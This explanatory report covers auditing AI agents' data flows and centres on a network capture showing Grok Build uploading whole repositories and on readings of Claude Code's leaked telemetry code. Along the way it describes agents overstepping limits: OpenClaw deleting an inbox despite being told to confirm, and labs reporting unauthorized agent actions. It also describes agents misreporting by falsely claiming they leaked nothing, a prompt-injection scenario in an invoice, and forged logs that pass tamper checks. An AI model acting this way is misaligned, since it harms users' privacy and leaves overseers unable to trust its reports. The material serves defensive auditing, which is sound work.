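# Checking what AI agents do and send on open and closed operating systems

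## What can be checked about an agent, and by whom

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, the screen or the command line. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent opens files, runs commands, fills in forms and sends messages, using rights its user has granted. Many agents now have system-level access, which means permission to act across applications, files or the whole screen, beyond a single application's own data. People who run such an agent on a computer that holds tax records and private letters have reason to ask what it reads, changes and sends elsewhere. How much a person can find out depends on who they are, as well as on the agent, the operating system and the company whose servers run the model.

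### A folder of invoices

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise forty invoices in a folder and save the totals in a spreadsheet. The client, the part of the agent that runs on the user's machine, receives the request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens next in a family of open-source agents. The client assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions to the model, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the request itself. It sends the list to the model, which returns a tool call, a structured instruction such as "list the files in this folder". The client runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the client reaches its step limit.

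The operating system is involved whenever a tool reads from or writes to the disk. To open an invoice, the client must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the user's account (or, on some systems, this particular program) has the right to open that file. The agent reads the forty invoices this way, and perhaps last year's folder too if the model requests it. Besides the spreadsheet the user asked for, the client may write records of its own to the disk. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, keeps plain-text transcripts of its sessions on the user's disk for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, and these may include text copied from the invoices.

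If the model runs on a remote server, the data it works on has to leave the user's machine, often more than once. If a client resends its whole message history at every step and reads forty invoices one at a time, it sends the text of the first invoice in about forty successive requests. *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, by the small firm Chaser Systems, documents this repetition in traffic the firm recorded from seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Most of Claude Code's requests were 200 or 300 KB and contained the entire history of prompts and tool calls, while OpenAI's Codex CLI repeated far less.

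Claude Code also sends telemetry, which is data about use, errors and settings that software sends to its maker, separate from the data needed for the task. Anthropic says this consists of metrics on speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths, plus error reports that go to an outside company, Sentry. Both are on by default for customers who connect directly to Anthropic, and those customers can switch them off. If Claude Code had to fetch a web page for the invoice task, for example to find an exchange rate, it would first send the site's name to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist.

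The service on the provider's server reads the request, runs the model, returns an answer and may then keep the data. Anthropic says it keeps data from consumer accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows the company to use it to improve its models. Users cannot confirm this from their own machines. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) divide an agent's data flows into four: user to agent, agent to user, agent to third parties, and third parties to agent. They identify the first and third as the points where sensitive data may leave the user's control.

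### Client, operating system, service

The client, the operating system and the remote service with its model can each be open or closed, in any combination, where "open" means that anyone may read the source code. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that one well-known user ran the popular agent OpenClaw, an open client, on a Mac mini, whose operating system is largely closed. Chaser Systems ran Claude Code, a closed client, on Linux, which is open. The phrase "an agent on an open platform" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which layer is open.

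The remote service is usually closed, whichever client the user picks. Some clients can use a model on the user's own machine, in which case the invoices don't have to leave the machine for the model to process them. A server can still store what it receives even if the model it runs has published weights, so publishing the weights is no substitute for running the model locally.

The service can also involve more than one company. When Chaser Systems tested Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, with an Anthropic model selected, every prompt went to a JetBrains server first. A business can also point the Claude desktop application at a model hosted by Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* says that the conversation then goes only to that host, but that the application still sends a small amount of operational telemetry to Anthropic by default.

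### The means of checking

Source code gives the widest view of a client, because a reader can find paths in the program that no test would trigger. However, the installed program may not match the published source, so some projects offer reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source and obtain an identical binary. The code also does not determine what the model will request. Pirch and colleagues note that the same written instructions can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. The provider may also change what an installed program does without an update, by using a server-side flag, which is a setting on its own servers. Chaser Systems found remote configuration like this in PyCharm, the JetBrains editor that hosts Junie. With telemetry on, the editor downloaded an extra 1.9 MB of settings, including which events to record and how large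 a batch to send. When the firm blocked that download, the editor did not create the telemetry requests.

Where the maker publishes no source code, an analyst can examine the shipped program. Disassemblers and decompilers turn machine code into a form a specialist can follow, and a plain search for readable text may find server addresses and the names of settings. This binary analysis has an advantage over reading source because the analyst studies the exact file that runs on the machine. But it is slow, because compilation removes most of the names and comments that make code legible, and some makers scramble their programs on purpose. The findings also hold for only one version. Like reading source, binary analysis can't reveal server-side flags or the model's choices.

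Permission settings are the easiest evidence to get. They show whether the invoice agent may open one folder or the whole disk, and whether it may send email, but not what it actually did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent has permission to email any address. The firm's settings show that the agent could have emailed anyone in March, but not what it sent.

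The layer that enforces a permission also matters. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents tend to place access checks in individual tools, so an agent can still use the command line to make a change that the file tool refuses. Agents also differ in what they refuse. When asked to list a file of Amazon cloud credentials outside the project folder, Gemini CLI refused, while Codex CLI, which Chaser Systems ran in its automatic mode, read the file without asking for permission. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) drew 32 candidate privacy controls from the documents of 22 companies, but its audit covered only what the companies document and did not test whether the controls work.

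Anyone using logs to check what an agent did first needs to know what wrote them. An operating system can keep an audit trail that the audited program cannot change, but an agent writes its own log, as Li and colleagues point out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the software that drives the agent writes the log.

A tamper-evident log reveals later deletions and alterations, but not what the agent's software omitted or falsified when it wrote the log. Dai and colleagues gave one coding agent a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, then made the agent's software write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed verification. Omissions also occur without any interference.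 SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, saved records that lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, because its software rejected certain replies from the model and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also kept a second record, outside the agent's software, of everything that passed between that software and the model. By comparing the two records, they caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. This gives users a good reason to prefer logs written by the operating system or a network gateway, though such a log may record that a program opened an invoice but not why.

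A network capture is a record of the traffic leaving a machine. To make the traffic readable, a proxy whose certificate the machine trusts sits between client and server, decrypts each request, stores a copy and passes the request on. Chaser Systems had to force all traffic through its proxy because some components ignored the ordinary proxy settings, and it needed much trial and error to get the agents to accept the certificate. The capture gives direct evidence of what was sent and how much. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* reports a capture of traffic from Grok Build, another coding agent, with 192 KB on the channel to the model and 5.1 GB on a separate channel to storage.

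A traffic capture covers only the sessions that someone recorded, and it can't show what the server does with the data it receives. Chaser Systems found that turning on an option on OpenAI's website that let the company train models on the user's code did not change Codex CLI's traffic.

Permissions show what an agent may do, logs show what it did, and network captures show what it sent, but none of them shows what a server later does with the data. Attestation can provide some of this information. Hardware in the server signs a statement identifying the software the server has loaded, and the client can refuse to send data unless the statement matches a published release. Apple built a cloud service for its AI features on this principle. The signature only identifies the software, so somebody still has to examine that software to learn whether it deletes the data after use.

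### Reasons for checking

A careless provider that collects too much data or leaves the wrong setting on makes no effort to hide it, so capturing network traffic during ordinary use will often expose the problem. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino et al., 2025) analysed the traffic of ten popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions and found that several sent whole web pages to their makers' servers. One of them, Merlin, also collected what the user typed into forms, including a social security number on a page of the US tax authority, and passed the user's questions to Google Analytics. The traffic shows what Merlin sent, but not whether anyone at the company intended it.

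A dishonest provider is harder to check because it expects people to look. It could delay an upload, or use a server-side flag to turn the upload on for a few accounts but not on researchers' machines. A single capture that shows no upload is therefore weak evidence that the agent never makes one. Source code, binary analysis and attestation are stronger evidence, as are captures made by different people at different times.

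A stranger may also control the agent through no fault of the provider. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent will read. One of the forty invoices might contain an instruction in white type to email the whole folder to some address. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the invoice text in one stream and cannot reliably tell commands from data. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text mixed in this way in all four agents they studied. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Krebs on Security, calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An invoice agent with email has all three, since invoices come from other people.

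In such a case, someone reading the client's source would find no malicious code, and the permission settings would look unchanged. Only a record of the run could show the theft. Agents can also often send data out with little restriction. In the Chaser Systems tests, Gemini CLI and, on most runs, Claude Code uploaded a file to a public sharing site after a single confirmation.

Finally, an agent may exceed its task with no attacker involved. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it mass-deleted messages from her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security. In 2026 several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorized actions during tests or training, some against outside organisations.

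An agent can disclose too much in ways that a network capture does not reveal. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that had learned something private about the user on one website and then acted on another. The agents were explicitly told not to disclose the information, but their actions gave it away in 61.1% of sessions. Some, for instance, chose the route that matched the user's affiliation, which would look like an ordinary click in a capture. In 34.5% of the leaking sessions, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing, so an agent's own account of its conduct is poor evidence.

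### Who is in a position to check

An ordinary user can look at permission settings, read the provider's documentation and open the local transcript if the client keeps one. A complete transcript would let the user notice that the invoice agent opened last year's folder, but the user can't confirm from any of these sources that a telemetry switch works. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that end users had no effective way to see, in real time, how an agent handled sensitive data and whether this matched the stated privacy policy. They built a tool to show this, which plugs into the software frameworks developers use to build agents. They assume that the companies behind the model and the tools follow the agreed protocol, so their tool offers little protection against a dishonest company.

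A skilled independent researcher with no special access can use a laptop and a proxy to record what a closed client sends and, with more time, reverse-engineer the client. The researcher cannot see what happens on the provider's servers, and licence terms may forbid some of the work. Results also go out of date quickly. The Chaser Systems captures cover 2025 versions, and an agent may have changed its behaviour many times since.

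An auditor with a contract or legal powers can ask for records that nobody else sees. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces one such route, a beta that gives enterprise customers access to transcripts held on Anthropic's servers, with prompts, responses and tool activity linked to a verified user identity. The beta does not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. The ordinary audit logs that an enterprise can export go back 180 days and omit the titles and contents of chats, according to Anthropic. Both kinds of record come from the provider, so an auditor who suspects the provider itself needs other evidence, such as a log from the customer's own network, or a legal right to inspect the servers.

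Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao and colleagues object that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. They propose fixing the terms of a check before anyone opens a log: the rule the agent should have followed, the actions and dates in question, the records and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict, which may be that the claim is undecidable.

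Zhao and colleagues also show that refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If a provider states that the agent sends only the forty invoices, one captured request containing another file disproves the statement. To support it, an auditor would need a record of everything that left the machine, from a source that the agent could not edit or bypass.

Few published investigations meet that standard, but a reader can still learn from each one what was checked, who checked it and how, and what remained unknown. In the Chaser Systems study, an engineer at the firm decrypted the traffic of seven agents to check the requests they made during scripted work on a small game. It remained unknown what the providers did with the data after it arrived.

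## Grok Build: a network capture of a coding agent's uploads

Grok Build is a command-line coding agent made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI. In early July 2026 it was still a closed client. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026), which an independent researcher published over the weekend of 11 July, records what version 0.2.93 sent from a Mac to xAI's servers. The program uploaded whole repositories (project folders with their change histories, which the version-control program Git maintains), including a file that the researcher had told the agent not to open. The 5.1 GB upload that Arize reported comes from this work.

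The researcher had no privileged access and needed only a consumer account, a free proxy program and some repositories planted with fake secrets. The write-up gives the commands and a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, so anyone repeating the test can first confirm that they have the same file.

### How the proxy made the traffic readable

Grok Build encrypts its traffic, as nearly all software now does. When a client connects, the server presents a certificate that ties the server's name to an encryption key. The client checks that an authority on the machine's trusted list signed the certificate. Client and server then agree on a key that only they hold. Someone watching the network can see which server the client contacted and how much data passed, but not the content.

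An intercepting proxy gets around this with the help of the machine's owner. cereblab used mitmproxy, which creates its own certificate authority the first time it runs. The researcher added that authority to the Mac's trusted list and started Grok Build with a setting that routed its traffic through the proxy. When Grok Build tried to reach xAI, the proxy answered in xAI's place with a certificate it had just made in xAI's name. Grok Build accepted the certificate because the machine trusted its signer, and encrypted the request with a key the proxy held. The proxy decrypted the request, saved a copy, encrypted it again and sent it to the real server over a second connection. The server's reply came back by the same route.

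A short script logged the address, the size and the server's status code for every request. An attempted upload can fail, but a status code of 200, the standard reply for success, means that xAI's server accepted the upload.

### A file the agent never opened

Decrypted traffic is bulky, and ordinary code can appear in it without being copied from a file, for instance because the model wrote something similar. The researcher therefore planted canaries, which are unique fake secrets, in files. A string such as CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS occurs nowhere else, so searching the captured data for it shows whether the file that held it left the machine. Because the secret is fake, the test exposes nothing of value.

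The researcher put the first canaries, two fake secrets, in a file named .env, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. After the agent read the project, both secrets appeared word for word in a 48,070-byte request to the model. An agent that uses a remote model has to send it some of what it reads, but the client had not blanked out the secrets first. The same text appeared in an archive of the session that the client prepared for upload to storage. The fake secrets did not have the format of real access keys, so the researcher allows that Grok Build might filter out keys whose format it recognises.

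In a control run, the researcher told the agent to reply "OK" without reading any files. The canary in the unread file did not appear in any request to the model. A tester who examined only the traffic to the model would have concluded that Grok Build sent just the files it read.

The storage traffic included a file that the agent had been told not to open. In a working codebase, the researcher planted a new canary in a file called never_read_canary.txt and gave the instruction "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." During that run, the client sent 152,102 bytes to xAI's storage address, and the server returned 200. The data was a git bundle, a single file into which Git packs a project's files and history. The researcher saved the bundle from the intercepted request and ran "git clone" on it, which rebuilt the project with 47 files and four commits (saved sets of changes).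 The copy included the unread file, with its canary intact. The same test on a second, unrelated repository produced a bundle of 31,743 bytes, from which the researcher recovered a different canary.

The network capture shows an upload through a channel separate from the model's and doesn't show what the model did. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an editorial from The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI systems, rightly makes this point against the many people who concluded that the model had ignored an instruction. The model may have obeyed fully while the client packaged the repository on its own. An instruction typed into an agent reaches the model but doesn't control the ordinary program code around the model.

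Other people found signs of the same behaviour. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*, a security specialist called Hari reverse-engineered the program and reported that it uploaded a complete codebase in a session where the model made no tool calls. A user called wetlink, commenting under the write-up, had a program with the same fingerprint on a second machine. Its local log showed that Grok Build had queued a copy of a codebase for upload 339 times, across four repositories. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. The log is weaker evidence than the bundle, because a queued upload may never be sent. Nor did cereblab count an emptied queue as proof, because the queue empties whether an upload succeeds or the client drops it.

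Because the bundle contained the history, it could also expose secrets that a developer had deleted long ago. The Hacker News advised users to replace any password or key that had ever been in a committed file, and said that files never committed stayed out of the bundle. Git bundles do work that way, but uncommitted files may also have left people's machines by another route. wetlink's log lists compressed archives of the codebase, and cereblab did not test whether those include files that Git ignores. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in a home directory and reported seeing it upload files that few people would commit to Git, including SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database, documents and photos.

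### Five gigabytes and 192 kilobytes

The bundles were small, so the researcher also tested how the upload grew with the project. The largest test repository held about 12 GB of random data, which hardly compresses, so the size of the upload would reflect the size of the repository. In the captured log, 73 uploads of about 75 MB each went to storage, and the server accepted every one. Together they came to 5,476,083,317 bytes, or 5.10 GiB (a gibibyte, GiB, is 1,073,741,824 bytes). Requests to the model in the same session totalled 196,705 bytes, about 192 KB. The ratio is:

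5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,839

The write-up rounds this to 27,800. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) gives "about 26,000", apparently from dividing the rounded sizes.

The upload did not depend on what the model read, since 192 KB of requests cannot contain 5 GiB of files. The order of events also supports this. Partway through the session, xAI's server began refusing requests to the model because the account had used up its free quota, but 76 storage requests succeeded at or after the first refusal.

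However, the ratio does not measure how much more Grok Build sent than a coding task needs, although Axios and others presented it that way. The log has five requests to the model and four refusals, so hardly any coding can have taken place. The researcher had also filled the repository with junk to make it large, and a small project would give a far lower ratio. The recording ended while the upload was still running, so a longer one might have given a higher ratio. The test establishes that at least 5.1 GiB left the machine, but not that all 12 GB would have followed. The researcher inferred what the big chunks contained from their volume, without unpacking them. The direct proof that file contents left the machine is the cloned bundles.

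The tests prove that Grok Build transmitted whole repositories and that xAI's servers accepted them. The evidence for where the data then went is a little less direct. The program contains the name of a Google Cloud storage area, "grok-code-session-traces", and a file that the client had prepared for upload listed destinations in that area. The researcher also watched uploads go straight to Google's servers during a 3 GB test but lost the log. The captures don't show whether xAI trained a model on the code, whether its staff looked at it or how long it stayed in storage, because all of that would happen on servers that a proxy on a user's machine can't observe.

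### What "Improve the model" controlled

xAI's consumer settings include a switch labelled "Improve the model". The researcher turned it off before the run that produced the first bundle, and Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway.

Grok Build fetches a list of settings from xAI's server. In the captured traffic, this list still contained "trace_upload_enabled": true and "upload_enabled": true when the switch was off. Those values determined whether the client uploaded data, and the switch only determined whether xAI could use it for training. Chaser Systems had similarly found that OpenAI's training option made no difference to Codex CLI's traffic.

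xAI later stated, in a thread that Willison quotes, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Musk likewise wrote that users' privacy settings "are always respected". For someone who had turned off "Improve the model" and assumed that this kept their code at home, the captured settings contradict the reassurance. xAI's sentence could still be literally true of some other control, and one did exist. The commenter wetlink found that adding "disable_codebase_upload = true" to a configuration file on the user's own machine blocked the repository upload, even when other settings tried to force it on. But few users can have known about it. cereblab found no description of the upload in the installation script or quick-start guide, though the researcher did not search all of xAI's documentation. Since xAI did not name the control it meant, outsiders can't test the statement as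 it stands.

xAI also directed consumers to a command, /privacy, which it said would turn off retention and delete data already synced. When cereblab tested the command through the proxy, it changed what xAI undertook to keep and did not block what the client sent. Later documentation is clearer on this point. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), an entry from a site that tracks software releases, records that by 28 July the command simply opened a settings page on coding data, retention and training, and that it left the telemetry and trace-upload settings alone. On the same day xAI added an explanation of the command and of a new consent screen for data retention to its security FAQ, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

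Even a careful tester can misread controls like these. At first, wetlink reported that Grok Build ignored two of the telemetry settings in its configuration file, then withdrew the claim. The settings did work, but leftover environment variables in wetlink's shell had been overriding them.

### Claude Code, Codex and Gemini

According to a summary in The Hacker News, cereblab also tested whether other coding agents sent a repository bundle. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but its run on a realistic task hit a usage quota and stopped early, so its result is incomplete.

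The Stochastic Parrot filled part of that gap in October 2026 by running newer versions of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI three times each. It planted canaries in four places and found neither canaries nor git bundles in the traffic. The only large transfer outside the model channel was about 400 KB of usage measurements from Codex, which contained metric names but no file contents. The results agree with the earlier comparison but add little support to it, because the runs used a single prompt on one machine with default settings, and the site's AI systems both ran and judged the test. The results also can't rule out an upload under other settings, on other accounts or in longer sessions.

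### The same program, a different result

On 13 July, Grok Build 0.2.93 stopped uploading repositories. cereblab had not installed an update, and six further tests of the same program produced no storage requests, The Hacker News reports. The server's settings now included "disable_codebase_upload": true, and "trace_upload_enabled" had changed from true to false. Peter Dedene, a developer, reported the same new value on his account. Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, also tracked the change, according to the newsletter writer Gergely in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*.

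These values are server-side flags, which limits what a one-time check can establish. Someone who downloaded version 0.2.93 on 14 July, confirmed its fingerprint and carefully captured its traffic would have found no repository upload, and could have concluded in good faith that the program doesn't upload repositories. A test of an identical file on 10 July would have found an upload. A capture therefore shows only how a program behaves with the settings that one account received on one day.

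xAI could also reverse the flag just as quietly. The Hacker News cites a separate analysis of version 0.2.99, which found that the upload code was still in the program and only the flag disabled it. xAI had not confirmed whether the change covered every account or was permanent. Users can check their own machines by repeating the capture, and doing so at irregular intervals makes them less likely to miss a temporary change. The local "disable_codebase_upload" setting offers more reliable protection because, in wetlink's tests, local settings overrode the server's. But Grok Build can update itself, and a new version may treat the setting differently, so wetlink published a script that repeats the check after each update.

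### Deletion and the published source

On 13 July Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". A network capture cannot confirm the deletion, because erasing a file on xAI's servers produces no traffic on the user's machine. Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion, or whether anyone had accessed the data beforehand. To check, an outsider would need access to xAI's systems, including its backups, or an auditor with such access. Deletion would not undo any past exposure, so replacing passwords and keys remained sensible whatever xAI did.

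xAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. With the source, outsiders could examine paths in the program that no capture had triggered. Willison found remnants of the code for uploading to Google's storage, but the function for uploading a session archive now did nothing except return a fixed error. When The Stochastic Parrot searched a later copy of the source for "disable_codebase_upload" and for the git bundle mechanism, it found neither.

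Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, suggests that xAI could in theory reactivate the upload without updating the client. That fits version 0.2.99, where a server-side flag blocked the upload, but not the function that Willison found. That function has an error written into its code, which a server setting can't remove, so xAI would have to ship a new version to restore it.

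xAI published the source as a single commit, without earlier history, so outsiders cannot see when it added the repository upload, what reason the developers gave or what the code looked like in version 0.2.93. The first published copy was labelled 0.1.220-alpha.4, and xAI replaced it a day later with one labelled 0.2.101 (Tech Dev Notes, *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092*, 2026). Neither label matches the version that cereblab tested.

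The published source may also not match the program that people install. According to the project's own description, *Grok Build*, SpaceXAI copies the source from its internal repository from time to time and publishes ready-made programs separately. A file in the published copy identifies the internal commit it came from, but outsiders can't open the internal repository to compare. Someone who doubts the ready-made program can build their own from the source, so they at least know which code they are running. The release also shows signs of haste. The engineer Elliot Arledge, whom Gergely quotes, found that the automated tests failed to compile, with more than 190 errors. After he repaired them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed.

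The client also continued to make uploads of some kind. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), which summarises the release notes for the 4 September version, describes "trace uploads" at the end of each turn. When a developer runs Grok Build from a script for a single task, the client now allows about 150 seconds or more on exit for pending uploads to finish. The notes do not specify what these uploads contain or which accounts have them switched on. They may be harmless records of errors and timings, and a new capture with canaries would be a quick way to check.

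Huxiu reports that Musk had said xAI would release the source code after a security audit. The code appeared about a day later, and xAI does not seem to have published any audit results. As of early October 2026, no regulator appears to have issued a finding on the uploads. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets*, but an AI system wrote the summary from news coverage, and the page carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The public evidence about the uploads still comes mainly from the researcher's captures and users' own logs.

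### What a capture can miss

Grok Build was fairly easy to inspect because it accepted the proxy's certificate. Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they store a record of the certificate or key their own server should present and reject any other, even one that the machine trusts. The proxy then can't read the traffic, so the tester has to modify the program or read the data before it is encrypted, for example from inside the kernel. According to Tech Dev Notes, a later version of Grok Build has a setting for adding trusted certificates, which should help companies that already inspect their own traffic.

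A proxy also removes only the connection's encryption. If a client encrypts a file before sending it, the tester sees the destination and size but not the contents. The tester would have noticed the 5.1 GiB upload from an idle agent by its size alone, but could easily overlook one encrypted password file among ordinary telemetry.

A tester's tools may miss some traffic. In an early draft, cereblab used a tool that counted the traffic of Grok Build's main process, saw less than 1 MB, and concluded that the large uploads were failing. The client was using a separate process for uploads and sending some data directly to Google's addresses, and the tool did not count this traffic. The researcher retracted the claim after the proxy recorded the uploads.

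Results can also differ between accounts. cereblab tested a consumer login, first on the free tier and then on a paid subscription. Those tests don't cover xAI's claim that it never stored code from business customers with "zero data retention" agreements. Only a capture from one of those customers' accounts could show whether the client sent their code.

Finally, a capture contains only the behaviour that the test triggered. The researcher saw Grok Build send a 64 MB repository in a single request, split a 600 MB one into many pieces, and use the direct route to Google at about 3 GB. A test of only a small project would have missed that route. Binary analysis can guide the capture. The researcher knew where to look because the readable text inside the program included the name of a data-collection component and the address of Google's storage service.

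## Claude Code: what its leaked source revealed

Claude Code is a closed client, but Anthropic accidentally released the source of one version at the end of March 2026, and outsiders have been able to read it since. A researcher had to record Grok Build's traffic to learn what it sent, whereas readers of Claude Code's source could look for the conditions that would make it send data and compare them with Anthropic's documentation.

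### A debugging file in version 2.1.88

Developers can install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Before each release, a build tool combines Anthropic's source files and shortens the names in them, which makes the code hard to read. A source map is a debugging file that links this code back to the original files and may contain them in full. Version 2.1.88, released on 30 or 31 March (reports differ), included a 59.8 MB source map. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on 31 March, and people copied the code to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* adds that the source map pointed to a zip archive of the source on Anthropic's cloud storage.

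Anthropic told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had got one of the few manual steps in the release process wrong. Anthropic then sent copyright notices. GitHub applied the first one to a network of 8,100 repositories, and a day later Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but one repository and 96 copies of it, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026).

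Reports differ on how much code leaked. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) gives 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, which Axios rounds to 500,000 lines and "nearly 2,000 files". *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives 163,000 lines in its title and 64,000 in its text. The lower counts probably leave out blank lines, comments or some folders, which would make 512,000 lines the size of the whole leak.

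### What outsiders could read before the leak

In September 2025 the programmer Mario Zechner showed in a talk that the shipped program was ordinary JavaScript with shortened names. In *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, Zechner (2025) reformatted the file, removed a check that blocked debugging, and changed how the program behaved. *How Claude Code actually works* went further with version 2.1.81, seven version numbers before the leak. It extracted about 3,000 modules, searched them for settings and server addresses, and captured live traffic where reading the code was not enough.

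Even without the leak, a patient specialist could therefore have learned much of what made news in April. The leaked source added the original names, the programmers' comments and some features that Anthropic leaves out of the public program.

### The code compared with the documentation

Anthropic's *Data policies* stated in October 2025 that Claude Code sent its usage metrics to an outside service called Statsig. Anthropic may have revised this text before the leak. By May 2026, it named itself as the recipient instead. In both versions, Anthropic promises that the metrics contain no code or file paths, but it describes what they do contain only as "latency, reliability, and usage patterns" and doesn't list what the client sends.

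Readers of the code supplied some of that list. *Do Not Blow Your Cover*, a post on a personal blog, lists session and user IDs, email addresses, an identifier for the user's organisation, platform details and the active feature settings. The client starts reporting when a session opens. "Usage patterns" might cover some of this, but neither version of the documentation mentions that an email address can accompany the data. The analysis of version 2.1.81 had already found that every request identifies the program's version, the type of computer and whether the user started Claude Code from a terminal or an editor, but it did not mention the email address.

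Michael Rakutko, who runs an analytics department, examined the event logging most closely. For *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions*, he decompiled the program, checked the result against the leaked source and counted 838 types of event. The client sends events in batches to Anthropic's servers. For each tool call, it records the tool's name, how long it ran and the size of its result. For each prompt, it records the length and whether the text matched a list of swear words and complaints, but not the text itself. Cherny confirmed the check for swearing and said Anthropic used it to judge whether people were having a good experience. The binary analysis had found 784 names of flags and events in version 2.1.81, most of them event names, so the scale of the logging was visible without the leak, though not from the documentation.

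In Rakutko's reading, Anthropic mostly keeps its promise about code and file paths. When the agent reads or edits a file, the client sends a hash of the path and another of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that can't be directly turned back into the original. But the same file always gives the same hash, so anyone who already has a copy of a file could check whether a user had worked on it, unless the client mixes in a secret value first. The client also sends the first word of each shell command unaltered, and that word can itself be a file path, as in Rakutko's example, "./deploy-prod.sh". He adds that some error messages can contain fragments of paths and commands. The client also sends the addresses of a company's internal tool servers in readable form, which doesn't break the promise as worded but might bother a company more than a leaked file name.

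The documentation doesn't cover the server-side flags, which Claude Code fetches from a system called GrowthBook. Anthropic can set these flags for a single user or a group. According to Rakutko, they can raise the share of events that the client records, start sending some events to Datadog, an outside monitoring company, and turn on a mode called enhanced telemetry. Neither version of the documentation mentions GrowthBook or Datadog. Both list Sentry as the recipient of error reports, but Rakutko doesn't include it among the services the client contacts, so either his list is incomplete or the documentation was out of date. The binary analysis had already described the flag system, including a flag for a new permission system, so what a user has to approve may also depend on a setting that Anthropic controls.

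The leaked source also contained a computer-use module, behind a flag named CHICAGO_MCP, that lets the model see the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. On a Mac, such a module works only after the user grants it permission to record the screen and control other programs. Anthropic's data usage pages don't mention the module, though the company may describe it elsewhere, and the analysis of version 2.1.81 doesn't list it. If the model runs remotely, screenshots would leave the machine just as file text does.

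Some of the findings are out of date. Rakutko found no mention in the code of DO_NOT_TRACK, a setting that many programs treat as a request to stop collecting data. By May 2026, Anthropic listed it among the settings that turn off Claude Code's satisfaction survey, but didn't say that it stops telemetry. Anthropic provides DISABLE_TELEMETRY to do that, and Rakutko's reading of the code confirms that it works.

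### Does Anthropic keep every file the agent reads?

A researcher called Antlers made the strongest accusation, to the news site The Register. Notebookcheck quotes it as "If the AI sees a file on your device, Anthropic possesses a copy." Notebookcheck goes further and says the user's complete working environment is mirrored to Anthropic's cloud. The accusation conflates three separate acts: sending a file to the model, keeping it afterwards, and copying it through some other channel.

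Claude Code sends what it reads, as any agent with a remote model must. According to AkitaOnRails, the client reads at most 2,000 lines at a time, so it may send only part of a file. It also sends text in background requests. Rakutko counted 40 kinds, most of which go to a smaller model, for jobs such as writing a session's title or condensing a long conversation. Some of them include the whole conversation. Anthropic's documentation says the client sends "all user prompts and model outputs". A newcomer might not realise that this includes the contents of files.

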